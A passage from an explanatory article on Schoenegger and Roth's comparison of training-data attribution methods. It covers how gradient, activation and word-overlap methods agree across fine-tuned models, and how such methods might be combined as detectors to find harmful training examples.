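- three that measure word overlap, including BM25

They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, then scored 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 combinations of model and task. One test measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

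Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods from the same family. Between methods from different families, it exceeded 0.65 only when one used word overlap and the other used text embeddings. Accuracy between any gradient method and any activation method was therefore 0.65 or below, so they disagreed on at least about a third of pairs. The groupings were similar across models and tasks.

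Even these figures overstate the agreement between methods, because the test allows the prediction to reverse the first method's ranking for any query. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.3 or −0.3. For example, the choices made by plain gradient similarity and influence functions could be predicted well from each other, although the average rank correlation between the two methods was close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full ranking. A simpler explanation is that the two rankings ran in the same direction for some queries and in opposite directions for others. A detector couldn't substitute one method for the other without knowing the direction in advance.

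Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a substitute that uses less compute from the same family as the method it replaces. This matters for a team that wants to filter a large dataset by activations before applying a gradient method to what remains, because any harmful example the first filter drops is lost, even if the gradient method would have ranked it highly.

They also suggest combining methods from different families. Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples. An activation detector catches 80 of the harmful examples and a gradient detector catches 60, and each wrongly flags 100 harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the combinations give these results:

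| Examples flagged by | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 92 | 199 | 32% |
| Both detectors | 48 | 1 | 98% |

A team could remove the examples that both detectors flag and have people read the rest.

But two methods with low agreement on random documents can still make the same mistakes near the top of their rankings. Refusals are a likely example, since adding them to the training data in *DATE-LM* lowered the scores of both activation and gradient methods. If both detectors flagged the same 100 refusals, requiring them to agree would not remove any of these false alarms. Schoenegger and Roth didn't test whether combining methods improves detection, so a team would first need to check how often its detectors wrongly flag the same examples.
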